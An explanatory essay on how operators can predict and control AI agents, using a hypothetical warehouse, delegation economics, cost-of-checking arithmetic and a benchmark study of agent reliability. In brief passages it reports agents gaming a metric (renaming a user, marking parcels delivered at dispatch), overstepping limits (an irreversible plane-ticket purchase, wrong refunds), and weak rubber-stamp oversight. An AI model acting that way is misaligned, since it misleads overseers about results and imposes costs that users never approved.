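# Predictability and Control When AI Agents Produce Results Their Operators Could Not Have Foreseen

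## What operators gain and give up when they hand a goal to an agent

An AI agent is a system that receives a goal and a set of tools and chooses its own steps towards the goal. The operator is the person or organisation that sets the goal and answers for what the agent does. Much of an agent's value comes from finding steps that nobody had to specify, including some its operator did not know were possible. This freedom also makes the agent harder to predict, and it can weaken the operator's control, meaning the ability to limit what the agent may do, stop or redirect it, and undo what it has done.

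A hypothetical warehouse ships 400 orders a day, and they take an average of 52 hours to reach customers. The manager tells an agent to bring the average below 40 hours without raising costs.

### How an agent works

Most current agents are built around a large language model, a program that has learned from very large amounts of text and that takes in and produces text. The model cannot change a database or book a van by itself, so the software around it does that. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how this works in Codex, OpenAI's software agent. The software sends the model the user's request, some instructions and a list of available tools. The model returns either a final message or a request to use a tool, such as a command to run. If it requests a tool, the software runs the tool, adds the output to the text so far and sends all of it back to the model. This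 repeats until the model produces a message for the user, and a single user request can involve hundreds of tool calls.

In the warehouse, the agent might use an early tool call to fetch last month's order records. The records show parcels standing for hours by the loading dock, so the agent next counts how many and for how long, and later edits the picking schedule. Different records would have led to different later calls. The agent forms its plan as it works, so the manager cannot see it at the start.

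An agent's tools limit what it can do. *How are AI agents used?* (2026) gives the example of ChatGPT, which can access a user's Google Drive only if the user enables a tool that leads there. A dedicated Drive tool would work, but so would general-purpose tools whose names don't suggest Drive access, such as a web browser with the user's login or a code tool with the right access tokens.

The agent's closing message also deserves some suspicion. Bolin notes that the main output of a software agent is often the code it changes on the user's machine, yet each turn ends with a message reporting that the job is finished. An operator who reads only that message is taking the agent's word for it. To verify the work independently, the operator has to inspect the files or, in the warehouse, the parcels.

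The older way to automate the warehouse is to write a program that follows fixed steps. At six each evening it sorts the next day's orders by postcode, divides them among eight vans and prints the lists. Anyone who reads the code can tell what steps it will take tomorrow. Anthropic's *Building effective agents* makes the same distinction among systems that contain language models, between "workflows", which follow code paths that a developer wrote in advance, and "agents", which direct their own process. It recommends workflows for well-defined tasks because they are predictable and consistent, and agents for open-ended problems where nobody can predict how many steps the work will take.

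This is more a scale than two categories. In *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory*, Miehling, Ramamurthy and colleagues (2025) look for three abilities: generating actions towards an objective, representing how actions lead to outcomes, and changing behaviour when that relation changes. A thermostat has only the first, while a self-driving car has all three to some degree. What the person specifies also changes along the scale, and *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of AI in machines and robots, describes this as a shift from actions towards outcomes.

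### The person picks the end, the agent picks the means

In the legal study *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI*, Reed, Austria and colleagues (2026) distinguish goal autonomy from solution autonomy. Goal autonomy is the freedom to choose the end, and only the human user has it. The user grants the agent solution autonomy, which is the freedom to choose the means. They argue that this freedom is why an agent's actions can be unexpected and unpredictable.

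An agent's plan is new to its operator only if the operator could not have predicted it. If the manager could predict exactly which plan the agent would arrive at, the manager would already have the plan and could hand it to a programmer. An agent can still save labour in that case, and Shavit, Agarwal and colleagues, in *Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems*, count offloading tasks that users already know how to do as a benefit. They also list tasks beyond the user's skills. On those tasks, the agent contributes what the user could not have predicted.

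Yampolskiy (2019), in *Unpredictability of AI*, develops this idea into a proof by contradiction. If a person could accurately predict the decisions of a system smarter than any person, that person could make the same decisions and would therefore be as smart as the system, which contradicts the premise. Despite the paper's broad title, the proof concerns only exact and consistent prediction of what a superhuman system will do, and Yampolskiy allows that statistical prediction can still beat chance. The proof does not apply to present agents in areas where they are weaker than their operators, though a weaker agent can also surprise people by searching where people seldom look.

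An agent can be unpredictable without being useful. Language models choose their words partly at random, so two runs on the same warehouse may produce two different plans, and both may be bad. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, whom Yampolskiy quotes, distinguishes the creative unpredictability of intelligence from the noise of a random number generator. An operator looking at one strange plan often can't tell which of these produced it, and has to check.

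The line between end and means is also less clear than Reed and colleagues draw it. *Agentic AI Autonomy Assessment* (2026), on supply chains, leaves ownership of the goal with the human at every level of autonomy (how far an agent acts without a person deciding or approving each step). As autonomy rises, the agent takes over more of the work of turning the goal into actions. At the lowest level it only executes. At higher levels it forms the tasks, then splits the goal into sub-goals, and at the top two levels it interprets the goal. In the warehouse example, "delivery time" can be measured from the order or from dispatch, and the average can fall while rural customers wait longer. An agent that decides which measure to use, or whether slower rural delivery is acceptable, is choosing part of the end, even if a human formally owns the goal.

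Shavit and colleagues describe a hypothetical case of this going wrong. A user outside Japan asks an assistant to buy supplies for a Japanese cheesecake, and it buys an expensive plane ticket to Japan. The user notices too late to get a refund. The assistant chose an absurd way to pursue the goal, and the purchase was not a reversible action, meaning one whose effects someone can undo at acceptable cost.

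The operator still chooses how much freedom to grant an agent. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025) treats autonomy as a design decision, separate from what an agent is able to do. On this view, an agent with many tools that stops to ask for feedback has less autonomy than a simple one that runs unattended in the background. The manager could therefore give the agent every available tool and still keep a human in the loop, a person who must approve each change before it reaches the vans. These approvals take time, so the manager loses some of the benefit of using an agent.

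### Steps, results and failures

When operators call an agent unpredictable, they may mean that they cannot predict its steps, its result, or when it will fail. An agent can be predictable in one of these respects but not in the others.

Yudkowsky's 2008 essay *Belief in Intelligence* describes a passenger whose friend is driving them to the airport in a strange city. The passenger cannot guess which way the friend will turn at any junction, but confidently expects to arrive because they believe the friend wants them to catch the flight, plans well enough to manage it, and knows the city. A reader commented that this is unremarkable, since people who set a thermostat to 20°C also know what the temperature will be without knowing when the heating will come on. The two cases do seem to have the same structure, but they differ in a way that matters to an operator, because a thermostat has only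 two or three actions, all harmless, while an agent with a code tool has a great many.

The fixed program's steps are certain. The vans leave in the printed order whether or not the bridge is shut, so on a bad day nobody knows when the parcels will arrive. An agent that reroutes around the bridge takes less predictable steps but makes the arrival time more predictable. Handing over the goal can therefore make results more predictable while making the steps less so, and many operators do it entirely for that reason.

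The airport inference fails, though, when one of the beliefs behind it is false. Miehling and colleagues describe a test in a simulated workplace where an agent could not find a particular user, so it gave another user that name. The equivalent in the warehouse would be recording parcels as delivered as soon as they leave the dock. The average would drop below 40 hours overnight, and a manager's prediction of that number could come true without deliveries getting any faster.

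Average performance doesn't show where an agent fails, so failures need separate treatment. *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* (2023) argues that anticipating every step is impractical and may not even be desirable, since people want outputs they cannot generate themselves. It is better to predict whether the system will perform well and safely in a particular case. The paper describes six hypothetical systems driving cars, all with the same average performance of 62.5%. One system's performance depends on how winding the road is, another's on fog, and two others' on both. The last two show no simple pattern, if they have one at all.

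Two warehouse agents might each meet their target on five days out of eight. One misses when it snows, so the manager calls in extra drivers on snowy days. The other misses for no visible reason, so the manager must either keep the extra drivers on every day or accept the misses. A buyer who compared only the averages would not see this difference.

Patterns an operator has learned from an agent's past behavior can also stop holding. *Visioning Human–Agentic AI Teaming* (Lou, Lu and colleagues, 2026) divides the uncertainty into what an agent does, what it produces and what governs it. The last of these makes old records unreliable, because a model update, new instructions, wider access to tools or accumulated memory can change how an agent behaves while its name stays the same. What the manager learned in February about how the agent handles snow may not hold after an update in March.

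A more capable agent's steps are not necessarily easier to predict. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) holds that uncertainty about a system's specific actions grows with its capability, even when people understand its goal. Its example is a chess match against Magnus Carlsen, in which an amateur cannot predict his moves but can be almost certain that he will win. This uncertainty has limits. Yudkowsky (2015), in *Cognitive uncontainability*, points out that a novice who cannot imagine what a chess program will play still knows that it won't knock over the board, because it has no arms. The manager can be about as sure that an agent with no means of paying won't buy a van, but much less sure once the agent has a browser and a saved company card.

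### Results beyond the operator's knowledge

A result can exceed what the operator knows because the operator could not have produced it, could not have foreseen it, or cannot judge it without help. Here are four results the warehouse agent might return.

| Result | Could the manager have produced it? | Could the manager have foreseen it? | Can the manager judge it now, unaided? |
|---|---|---|---|
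| Much shorter routes for the eight vans | No | Yes | Yes |
| Carrier collection moved from 6 pm to 4 pm | Yes | No | Yes |
| A stock plan based on a forecast of winter demand | Yes | Yes | No |
| New shelf positions for 9,000 items, from a forecast with hundreds of inputs | No | No | No |

The manager expected shorter routes. No dispatcher could have worked them out by hand, but anyone with a map and a calculator can confirm that each address appears once and that the total distance has fallen. This doesn't show that no shorter set of routes exists, which is much harder to check. *The Future of Facts* (2026) gives several examples of answers that are easier to check or recognise than to produce. People can pick out a name from a list when they could not recall it, many computing problems seem harder to solve than to check, and readers can recognise the brilliance of Shakespeare's prose without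 being able to write like him.

The earlier collection time was a surprise only because everyone had been thinking about vans and hadn't looked at the dock. The manager could have found it in an afternoon with a spreadsheet. Being unexpected doesn't make the result harder to check, since the manager can try the earlier time for a week, see from the clock whether it helps, and move it back if it doesn't.

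The stock plan poses a different problem. The manager draws one up every autumn and knew that the agent would propose one. But being able to make a forecast does not help much in judging whether someone else's is right, and neither forecast can be checked until winter.

*Ascertaining Learning* (2026), on AI in university mathematics, argues that overseeing an AI takes little skill when its work is easy to check, but otherwise requires full competence. For example, a student who can state the formal definition of a limit but cannot use it may struggle to tell whether an AI-written argument that relies on it is sound. The paper adds that AI is most useful for exactly the tasks that lack an easy check. *A Visionary Look at Vibe Researching* (2026), on handing research work to AI, likewise holds that the tasks most worth delegating are the hardest to verify.

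That is too strong as a general rule, because the van routes are well worth delegating and easy to check. *The Novelty Bottleneck* (Liang, 2026) treats novelty and checkability as separate dimensions, and the examples support this: a new algorithm that comes with a set of tests is novel and checkable, product strategy is novel and hard to check, and a standard report is routine but somebody still has to read it. Liang's "novelty" is the share of decisions where the agent cannot infer what the human wants, which is not the same as the operator's surprise. But whether anyone foresaw a result is also separate from whether anyone can check it, as the collection time shows.

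### Where "trust but verify" comes from

"Trust but verify", as a policy for agents, means letting an agent work without step-by-step approval while checking what it did or produced. The phrase is a Russian proverb, *doveryai, no proveryai*, which the writer Suzanne Massie taught Ronald Reagan in the 1980s. He used it often in arms-control talks with the Soviet Union. When he repeated it in December 1987 at the signing of the treaty that eliminated both countries' intermediate-range missiles, Mikhail Gorbachev remarked that Reagan said it at every meeting.

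Verification under that treaty was fairly well defined. The two governments had agreed which missiles and launchers it covered, where they were and how inspectors would count them. Both sides had built such weapons and could recognize them. An operator checking an agent's work may have nothing comparable, because it is hard to agree in advance how to inspect a result nobody foresaw. For example, a manager who planned to audit van mileage has no check ready for a change at the dock.

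When applied to agents, the phrase can mean two things, and a company that adopts it may mean either. The first is to check every result before relying on it. The manager tests each proposed schedule before it reaches the warehouse floor, trusting the agent with the steps but not with the outcome. This works only for results that the manager, or someone the manager can call on, can judge. The second is to let results take effect and check some of them afterwards, such as twenty delivery records every Friday. The manager then also trusts the agent with every record that nobody checks. A sample like that will catch frequent failures but may well miss rare ones, and it protects the operator only if the damage can still be undone on Friday, which would not have been the case for the ticket to Japan.

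## What theories of delegation say about giving up control

Shareholders face the warehouse manager's problem when they hand decisions to executives who know the business better than they do, and so do savers who hand their money to financial advisers. Decades before anyone could give a goal to a software agent, economists built models of when such delegation is worthwhile. In these models, a principal deals with someone who is better informed and wants something slightly different. An operator is a principal in this sense, but the better-informed party in the original papers is a person, and a few of the results depend on that.

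### Formal and real authority

Aghion and Tirole's *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (1997) distinguishes formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, the effective control over decisions. A boss with formal authority can always overrule a subordinate. But if she knows much less than the subordinate, and their aims are not too far apart, she does better to approve the subordinate's proposal than to risk picking something worse, so the subordinate has the real authority.

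In their model the subordinate examines several projects that initially seem identical. With probability e the subordinate learns what each would yield and recommends a favourite. The boss investigates too, and succeeds with probability E. Her best project would earn her B. The subordinate's favourite would earn her only αB on average, where α is a number up to 1 that measures how well their interests agree. If she keeps the right to decide, she can expect EB + (1 − E)eαB, before subtracting the cost of her own investigation. If she gives that right to the subordinate, she can expect eαB + (1 − e)EB.

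Suppose, for illustration, that B = 100, α = 0.7, e = 0.6 and E = 0.2. Keeping authority is then worth 53.6 to her, and giving it away is worth 50. The difference of 3.6 comes from the 12% of cases in which both she and the subordinate know the answer, where she loses 30 on average by not getting her way. Delegating can still be better, because a subordinate whom nobody can overrule has more reason to investigate. If e rises to 0.7 and her effort stays the same, delegation is worth 55.

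This argument from initiative applies only loosely to AI agents. An employee wants the perks and career benefits that come with a favourite project, but an AI agent has no career, and the operator can usually make it search more by paying for more computing time.

Rubber-stamping carries over much better, because it depends mainly on what the principal knows. Aghion and Tirole list overload and urgency among the things that give subordinates more real authority. They also mention the external members of a thesis jury, who usually have to accept the thesis if they took no interest until it arrived. A manager may have an hour to look into each proposal from one agent but not from thirty, so E falls towards zero as agents are added, even though the approval screen looks the same.

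Blind approval makes sense in this model partly because Aghion and Tirole assume that the subordinate's favourite project never leaves the boss worse off than doing nothing. Operators of AI agents can't assume that. In a footnote, Aghion and Tirole consider what changes if one of the serious projects would do harm. The boss still can't tell which project is best, but she can refuse to sign until she has seen evidence that the proposal is not the harmful one. This works only with what they call hard information, which she can verify herself at no cost. A bare recommendation is soft information. The manager who cannot judge new shelf positions for 9,000 items can still check that every item has a place and that nothing over 15 kilos sits above head height. These checks rule out some of the ways the layout could hurt someone, though they don't show that it is a good layout.

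An approval record doesn't show who has real authority. The essay *rubber stamp errors* distinguishes a powerless rubber stamp, where the agent really decides, from a powerful one, where the possibility of refusal keeps the agent from acting against the principal's wishes. Both approve nearly everything, so an operator can find out which kind it has only by planting errors or running a similar test.

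Aghion and Tirole also describe what they call contingent delegation, which is close to "trust but verify". The subordinate acts without prior approval, and the boss evaluates the result afterwards and can reverse it at a cost. She does so only when the gain exceeds the cost. If undoing a van schedule costs 30 and the better schedule would bring in 20 more, the worse schedule stands. The cost of reversal therefore determines how much control she keeps, from nearly all of it when the cost is close to zero to none when the action is irreversible.

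### The standard case, with numbers

Keeping the decision also has a drawback, because the principal must then rely on what the better-informed party chooses to report. Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, worked out how much a biased expert will reveal. Dessein (2002), in *Authority and Communication in Organizations*, compared listening to such an expert with handing over the decision. Ottaviani (2000), in *The Economics of Advice*, calculated the losses in the simplest version of the problem, for savers whose financial adviser may earn commission.

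The same version applies to the warehouse. Each Saturday, the right share of the van fleet to send out is x, which is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. The agent can work out x from the order data, but the manager can't. The manager's loss is the square of the gap between the share sent out and x. The agent's target overweights speed, so it would choose a share of x + b.

If the manager delegates, the agent sends out x + b every week and the loss is always b². If the manager decides alone, the best choice is to send half the fleet, and the average loss is 1/12. Delegating is better when b² is less than 1/12, that is, when b is below about 0.29, which is the standard deviation of x. In this case, the manager should delegate if the agent's bias is smaller than the manager's typical error when deciding alone.

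The manager could also ask the agent for x and then decide. Suppose b is 0.1. If the manager believed exact reports, the agent would report x + 0.1 to get the number of vans it prefers. A manager who knows this would subtract 0.1, the agent would add more, and the manager could no longer learn x from exact reports. The agent can still give a coarse report, either "quiet" for x below 0.3 or "busy" for x above it, and the manager then sends out 15% or 65% of the fleet. When x is 0.3, the agent would like to send out 40%, which is equally far from 15% and 65%, so it has no reason to misreport on either side of the boundary. The average loss is 0.031, about three times the loss from delegating.

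A manager who knows the size of the bias can do better than plain delegation by capping what the agent may choose. According to Ottaviani, the best cap is 1 − b, so when b = 0.1 the agent may send out at most 90% of the fleet. This cap reduces the loss from b² to b² − (4/3)b³.

| Bias b | Delegate | Delegate with the best cap | Decide on the agent's report | Decide alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.003 | 0.002 | 0.016 | 0.083 |
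| 0.10 | 0.010 | 0.009 | 0.031 | 0.083 |
| 0.20 | 0.040 | 0.029 | 0.061 | 0.083 |
| 0.27 | 0.073 | 0.047 | 0.083 | 0.083 |
| 0.35 | 0.123 | 0.065 | 0.083 | 0.083 |

At a bias of 0.27, the agent's reports are worthless because it would not truthfully send even a coarse message, but the operator still does better by delegating than by deciding alone. An operator can therefore be right to let an agent act even when it should ignore the agent's reports. The cap makes little difference when the bias is small, but at 0.35 plain delegation is the worst choice in the table and capped delegation is the best.

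Dessein shows more generally that a principal does better by delegating a decision than by asking the agent for information and then deciding, as long as their conflict of interest is not too large relative to the principal's uncertainty.

The analogy with AI is weakest in the report column, which assumes that the sender foresees how the receiver will discount a message and exaggerates to match. If an agent honestly reports x, the manager can send out exactly the right number of vans and lose nothing, a better result than in any other column. So the case for delegating to an AI agent holds only if its reports are strategic or the manager cannot turn an honest report into a decision. The second condition is fairly common, since nobody can read a forecast with hundreds of inputs and then place 9,000 items by hand.

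Even among people, reports are better than the theory predicts. *Leveraging private information when interests diverge* (Dominguez-Martinez and Sloof, 2026) describes a laboratory game in which a manager picks one of three projects and only the worker knows which of four situations they are in. In three situations, both want the same project. In the fourth, the manager's favourite pays the manager 120 and the worker 10, the worker's favourite pays the reverse, and a compromise pays each of them 80. By the paper's calculation, a manager who delegates should allow all three projects if the chance of agreement is above 70%, forbid the project the worker favours in the fourth situation if the chance is between about 52% and 70%, and allow only one project below that. Managers who delegated tightened the restrictions as agreement became less likely. But many kept the decision and asked the worker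 for a message, and workers almost always told the truth except when interests clashed.

In summarizing the theory, they also warn that the advice to delegate assumes the principal knows the bias. If the bias depends on things only the agent can see, either arrangement can be better.

### Keeping a veto

Many operators want an arrangement between full control and full delegation, in which the agent proposes and a person can refuse. Dessein finds that keeping this veto usually makes the principal worse off unless the conflict of interest is extreme, even though the principal can choose not to use it. A likely reason is that an agent that expects refusals will propose what it thinks will be accepted instead of what it knows to be best.

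*Delegation versus Veto in organizational games of strategic communication* reaches the opposite result in a different model. A veto beats delegation at any feasible level of disagreement if the veto makes the agent shelve poor proposals it would otherwise have carried out, and if such proposals are likely enough. The dispute is about what a veto deters. For AI agents, that depends on whether their training or instructions make them respond to the prospect of refusal, which an operator can't determine from the model.

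Approval screens usually offer a yes or a no to one proposal. *Accept or Reject* finds that, for such decisions, a principal with no information of their own gets the same outcome from approving or rejecting on the agent's advice as from delegating the decision outright. An approval step changes results only if the approver has information of their own or can get it.

### When checking pays

The loss formulas above leave out imperfect checks, which miss some failures and occasionally reject good work. Suppose an agent's result is good with probability p. A good result is worth V, and an uncaught failure causes a loss of L. Each check costs c, catches a share d of the failures and wrongly rejects a share f of the good results. Any rejected result is worth nothing.

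Without checking, the expected value is pV − (1 − p)L. With checking, it is p(1 − f)V − (1 − p)(1 − d)L − c. Subtracting one from the other shows that checking pays when

c + pfV < (1 − p)dL

The left side is the loss from running the check, including the good work it discards, and the right side is the damage it prevents. Here is an example with invented numbers: V = 100, c = 10, d = 0.8 and f = 0.02.

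| Success rate p | Loss L from an uncaught failure | Value without checking | Value with checking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 2,000 | −5 | 63.1 |
| 0.995 | 2,000 | 89.5 | 85.5 |
| 0.995 | 20,000 | −0.5 | 67.5 |

At a success rate of 95%, this agent is worth using only if the operator can check its work. At 99.5%, checking costs more than it saves, and even a perfect reviewer, who caught every failure and rejected no good work, would only just earn back the 10 that a check costs. If a failure costs ten times as much, checking is worthwhile again. The break-even point is a success rate of about 99.25%, or one failure in 133, when L is 2,000, and about one failure in 1,300 when L is 20,000.

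Results beyond the operator's knowledge lower the share d, because a reviewer who cannot judge a result unaided doesn't have a d of 0.8. If this reviewer rejects a fifth of the results more or less at random, then at a success rate of 95% and L = 2,000, the rejections gain an average of 1 per result, while reviewing costs 10. But d doesn't need to be high when failures are common and expensive. At the same 95%, an automatic test that caught only one failure in eight would just about break even if it had the same cost and false alarms as the reviewer with a d of 0.8.

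Checking only a sample of the results, like the manager's twenty delivery records every Friday, produces a gain or loss in proportion to the share checked. The operator should therefore check every result if checking produces a net gain and none otherwise. Sampling is still useful because it helps the operator estimate p. The whole calculation depends on p, and short trials give poor estimates of it. An agent that fails one time in twenty will complete twenty tasks without a failure more than a third of the time, so the operator can't use a clean trial of that length to distinguish the first row of the table from the second.

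The formula also treats all failures alike, although what matters is how much damage review prevents. If reviewers catch typing errors but miss the more damaging mistakes, the share of failures caught overstates the share of damage prevented.

### Whether anyone can predict a more capable agent

Some writers on AI argue that no operator will be able to predict an agent more capable than themselves. *Vingean uncertainty*, an entry on Arbital, a reference site where Yudkowsky set out many of his ideas, argues for a more moderate version. It holds that people facing a sufficiently intelligent program become less confident about its exact actions and more confident about their outcome. The entry rejects the view that people can know nothing about minds smarter than their own.

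Yampolskiy's proof by contradiction concerns only the agent's actions. It assumes that anyone who can predict a decision can also make it, so a person who foresaw every decision of a smarter agent would be as smart as the agent.

The proof in Yampolskiy's paper rules out only perfect prediction. The title of the journal version reflects this limit by referring to "accurately predicting all actions" of a smarter agent. The proof would still hold if a person could foresee 99 moves in 100. An operator cannot use it to estimate how many surprises to expect or how large they will be.

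The inference from predicting a decision to being able to make it also holds only if the person predicts unaided. An operator can run the agent on a copy of the warehouse database and read the schedule it produces. This shows what the agent is likely to do tomorrow without making the operator any better at scheduling. The dry run is imperfect, because two runs can differ and tomorrow's data will differ too, but the proof does not apply to it and operators can do it today.

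*Unpredictability and the Increasing Difficulty of AI Alignment for Increasingly Intelligent AI* raises the same concern but criticizes past arguments for unpredictability as brief, rather informal and unconnected to current machine learning. That criticism seems fair. Yampolskiy's argument relies heavily on the word "smarter", but present agents are better than their operators at some decisions in a task and worse at others.

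The usual reply is that operators don't need to predict an agent's actions, just as the amateur facing Carlsen doesn't need to predict his moves to know who will win. *What is Vingean uncertainty?* compares Carlsen with an opponent who picks at random among moves that look reasonable. The amateur is equally unsure of the next move in both games, but has no reason to expect the random player to win. The amateur's confidence that Carlsen will win comes from knowing what kind of process chooses his moves.

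That confidence is harder to justify outside chess. The rules of chess define winning, but in most real tasks, as the extract from Yampolskiy's paper in Mind Matters (2019) points out, people may know the goal only in abstract terms, such as making the world better. The confidence also depends on skill affecting the outcome. AI Impacts, a research project on the future of AI, notes that in chaotic systems a small initial uncertainty makes exact prediction impossible for any intelligence, although the statistics may stay predictable. For example, a highly capable agent can plan well for an average winter, but it can't predict in October which Saturday in January it will snow.

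A second reply is that operators can prove limits on what an agent does without predicting what it does. Arbital's *Vinge's Principle* holds that whoever approves the design of a smarter agent must do so without knowing its exact inputs, internal states or outputs. The approval therefore has to rest on statements that cover every possibility, such as "whatever it outputs, the following stays true". For example, an agent whose login can read the payroll but not change it will not change anyone's wages through that login, whatever it plans. A well-known theorem in computer science rules out a general method for determining how every program will behave, but it doesn't rule out proofs about a particular program or the restrictions on its access.

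Eslami and Yu (2026), in *A Control-Theoretic Foundation for Agentic Systems*, apply this idea to controlling machines such as vehicles and robots. They consider an AI agent that may adjust a controller's settings, switch between control strategies, call on outside tools and revise the objective while the machine is running. They derive limits on how fast the agent may adapt, how often it may switch and how long its decisions may take. Within those limits, the machine stays stable whichever settings the agent picks. They also show that adapting and switching can each be safe alone but cause instability together, so testing one ability at a time isn't enough. Such proofs need equations that describe the system being controlled, which exist for a vehicle but not for a warehouse full of people. Stability also doesn't ensure that the machine is doing the right job.

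### A claimed bound on agency and predictability

*A Mathematical Theory of Agency and Intelligence* (Hafez, Nazeri and colleagues, 2026) defines a quantity called bi-predictability, P, and claims to show mathematically that the trade-off between "predictive grip and freedom of action" is a physical constraint, with bounds that tighten as systems gain autonomy. This would settle much of the question if it were a result about operators.

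Their measure, P, uses entropy, the average uncertainty in a variable, in bits. A fair coin toss has one bit. P is the information that an agent's observation and action together share with the outcome, divided by the sum of the entropies of the observation, the action and the outcome. The shared information can never exceed half of that sum, so P is at most 1/2.

They prove that much, and the proof already includes actions. The abstract also lists as proved the further claim that P must be lower once a system has agency. But in the body of the paper they concede that the same ceiling of 1/2 applies "in principle", and they argue from intuition that agents fall short of it. An agent reaches the ceiling if, for example, it observes one coin toss and chooses its action by tossing a second coin, and the outcome records how both coins fell. The observation has one bit, the action one and the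 outcome two, for a total of four. The observation and action together determine the outcome, so they share two bits with it, and P is 2/4, or 1/2.

Hafez and colleagues could answer that the coin-tosser is not an agent by their definition. It has a choice of actions and its actions make a difference, as they require. However, they also require that predicting outcomes from causes be either harder or easier than predicting causes from outcomes, and here the two are equally easy. But any system with such an imbalance automatically falls below 1/2, so the drop follows from the definition and can be arbitrarily small.

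The coin-tosser also shows that P doesn't measure what an operator wants to know, since the formula has no term for what an operator knows or expects. The coin-tosser has the highest possible P, yet nobody can guess its next action better than half the time. If an agent always does the same thing in surroundings where the outcome is pure chance, its operator can predict every action, but its P is zero.

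Hafez and colleagues measured P at about 0.48 for a simulated double pendulum, which takes no actions, and 0.33 for AI agents steering a simulated running robot. They sorted the pendulum's readings into 16 bins per variable and the robot's into three, so part of the gap may come from the method. They then disturbed the robot in 168 trials, for instance by increasing gravity or adding sensor noise. An alarm based on P and three related quantities detected 89% of the disturbances, while one based on the robot's reward detected 44%. However, any of four quantities could trigger the first alarm and only one could trigger the second, and the paper reports no rate of false alarms. Even so, a monitor of this kind could help an operator notice a change in how an agent interacts with its surroundings, perhaps before its results get worse.

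### What the models leave out

In the delegation model, the agent has one fixed bias, b, which the principal knows. An operator of an AI agent seldom knows the bias, which may differ from task to task and shift with an update. Ottaviani shows that when the bias is unknown, the loss from delegating is the average of b², which can be far more than the square of the average bias. Suppose an agent has no bias in nine weeks out of ten and a bias of 0.5 in the tenth. Its average bias is 0.05, and the square of that is 0.0025, but the average loss is 0.025, ten times as much. If the bias is equally likely to go in either direction, delegating may also stop being the better option. With a bias of 0.1 in either direction, a principal who decides based on the agent's report can reduce the loss to about 0.009, slightly less than the 0.010 from plain delegation.

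Agents also make mistakes that have nothing to do with having different goals. Ottaviani models this by letting the adviser's information be right with probability t and pure noise otherwise. The loss from delegating becomes (1 − t²)/12 + b². With t at one half and b at 0.1, the loss is 0.073, still slightly better than deciding alone. But the formula assumes the adviser is well calibrated, meaning that its confidence matches how often it is right. The adviser knows that half of its information is noise, so it stays closer to the middle. An adviser that treated every signal as certain would raise the loss to 0.093, and the manager would do better to ignore the adviser and send out half the fleet every week.

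The most serious gap is the squared loss. In the standard case, delegation produces a loss of exactly b² every week, so no week is worse than another. The largest possible miss within the fleet, sending out every van when none should go, produces a loss of 1, which is only twelve times the average loss from deciding alone. A real agent is more likely to be right for months and then make a severe error, such as deleting the order records. Suppose an agent is exactly right 999 times in 1,000 and as wrong as possible once. Under squared loss its average loss is 0.001, and delegating looks far better than deciding alone. But if the loss from that one failure is more than about 83 on the same scale, the manager would have been better off without the agent. An average also doesn't show whether any single loss is large enough to close the warehouse.

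The small numbers in the table understate how much a cap helps with this. Setting the best cap in Ottaviani's model requires knowing b, the agent's bias, but a manager can rule out an action that would be wrong in every situation without knowing it. For example, the manager can refuse the agent permission to delete order records without having any view about Saturdays.

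## Controlled tests of how predictable agents are

To use the delegation formulas, an operator needs to know how often an agent succeeds and whether its failures follow a pattern. Researchers usually estimate the success rate with a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with known answers, and report the share of tasks an agent gets right in one run. That share does not show whether the failures follow a pattern, because two agents can both score 60% when one solves the same 60% of tasks in every run and the other has a 60% chance of solving each task.

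Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, set out to measure such differences. They divided reliability into consistency, predictability, robustness and safety, drawing on aviation, nuclear power and other fields where engineers assess reliability separately from average performance. Their "predictability" covers only whether an agent's stated confidence shows when it will fail, while their "consistency" covers whether its steps, results and costs repeat across runs.

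### Fifteen models, two benchmarks, twelve metrics

Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, on two benchmarks. GAIA has 165 questions that require web browsing, file handling and several steps of reasoning. τ-bench simulates airline customer service, where the agent talks to a customer and can change bookings or issue refunds. They used only 26 of the 50 airline tasks because earlier researchers had found errors in the other 24.

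Each agent attempted each task five times. The team also reworded the instructions, made tool calls fail with a probability of 20%, and changed data formats without changing their meaning, such as from 14:00 to 2:00 PM. After finishing a task, the agent rated its confidence from 0 to 100. A separate language model checked the records of each run for broken rules, such as a refund of the wrong amount.

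All twelve metrics run from 0 to 1, and higher is better. The ranges below come from Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, the team's public scoreboard, which averages scores across the two benchmarks.

| Dimension | What the metrics compare or measure | Lowest and highest of 15 agents |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Outcomes, kinds of action, order of actions, and resources used across runs | 0.69 to 0.84 |
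| Predictability | Calibration, discrimination, and a Brier score that combines them | 0.43 to 0.84 |
| Robustness | Accuracy with failing tools, changed formats or reworded instructions, relative to normal accuracy | 0.84 to 0.99 |
| Safety | Share of tasks without a violation, and how mild the violations are | 0.77 to 1.00 |

The overall reliability score averages the first three dimensions. Rabanser and colleagues left safety out because an average could hide catastrophic harm that an agent does only 1% of the time. Most safety violations were mild, and the newest models committed fewer, but wrong charges and refunds remained the most common kind.

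### Repeating the same task

Outcome consistency is the average of (2p − 1)² over all tasks, where p is the share of successful runs on a task. An agent that succeeds in 9 out of 10 runs on a task scores (1.8 − 1)² = 0.64 on it. With 5 successes in 10 it scores 0, and with none it scores 1, because an agent that always fails is perfectly consistent.

This measure is coarse because the experiment ran each task only five times. One failure lowers a task's score from 1 to 0.36, and two lower it to 0.04. The formula in an earlier preprint gave zero to any task with both successes and failures. The team corrected it after several people pointed out the mistake, so the preprint's consistency scores are not comparable with the current ones.

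Outcome consistency ranged from 0.55 to 0.87. The least accurate agent on the scoreboard solved 16.7% of tasks but had the fifth-highest consistency, 0.80, because it mostly failed the same tasks each time. An operator therefore has to read this metric alongside accuracy.

The agents chose similar kinds of action from run to run, with scores of 0.77 to 0.90, but the order was less stable, at 0.58 to 0.78. In the warehouse, such an agent would always read the order records, count the parcels at the dock and edit the schedule, but would sometimes edit before counting. A manager who reviewed one run would have a good idea of which tools the agent would use in the next run, but a worse idea of when it would make changes.

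These runs probably vary less than ordinary use does. Rabanser and colleagues set the temperature to zero where the model allowed it, which removes the deliberate randomness in a model's choice of words. The remaining differences came from sources such as rounding in the hardware and the number of other requests on the server. They acknowledge that agents may be less reliable at higher temperatures, which sometimes give the best accuracy.

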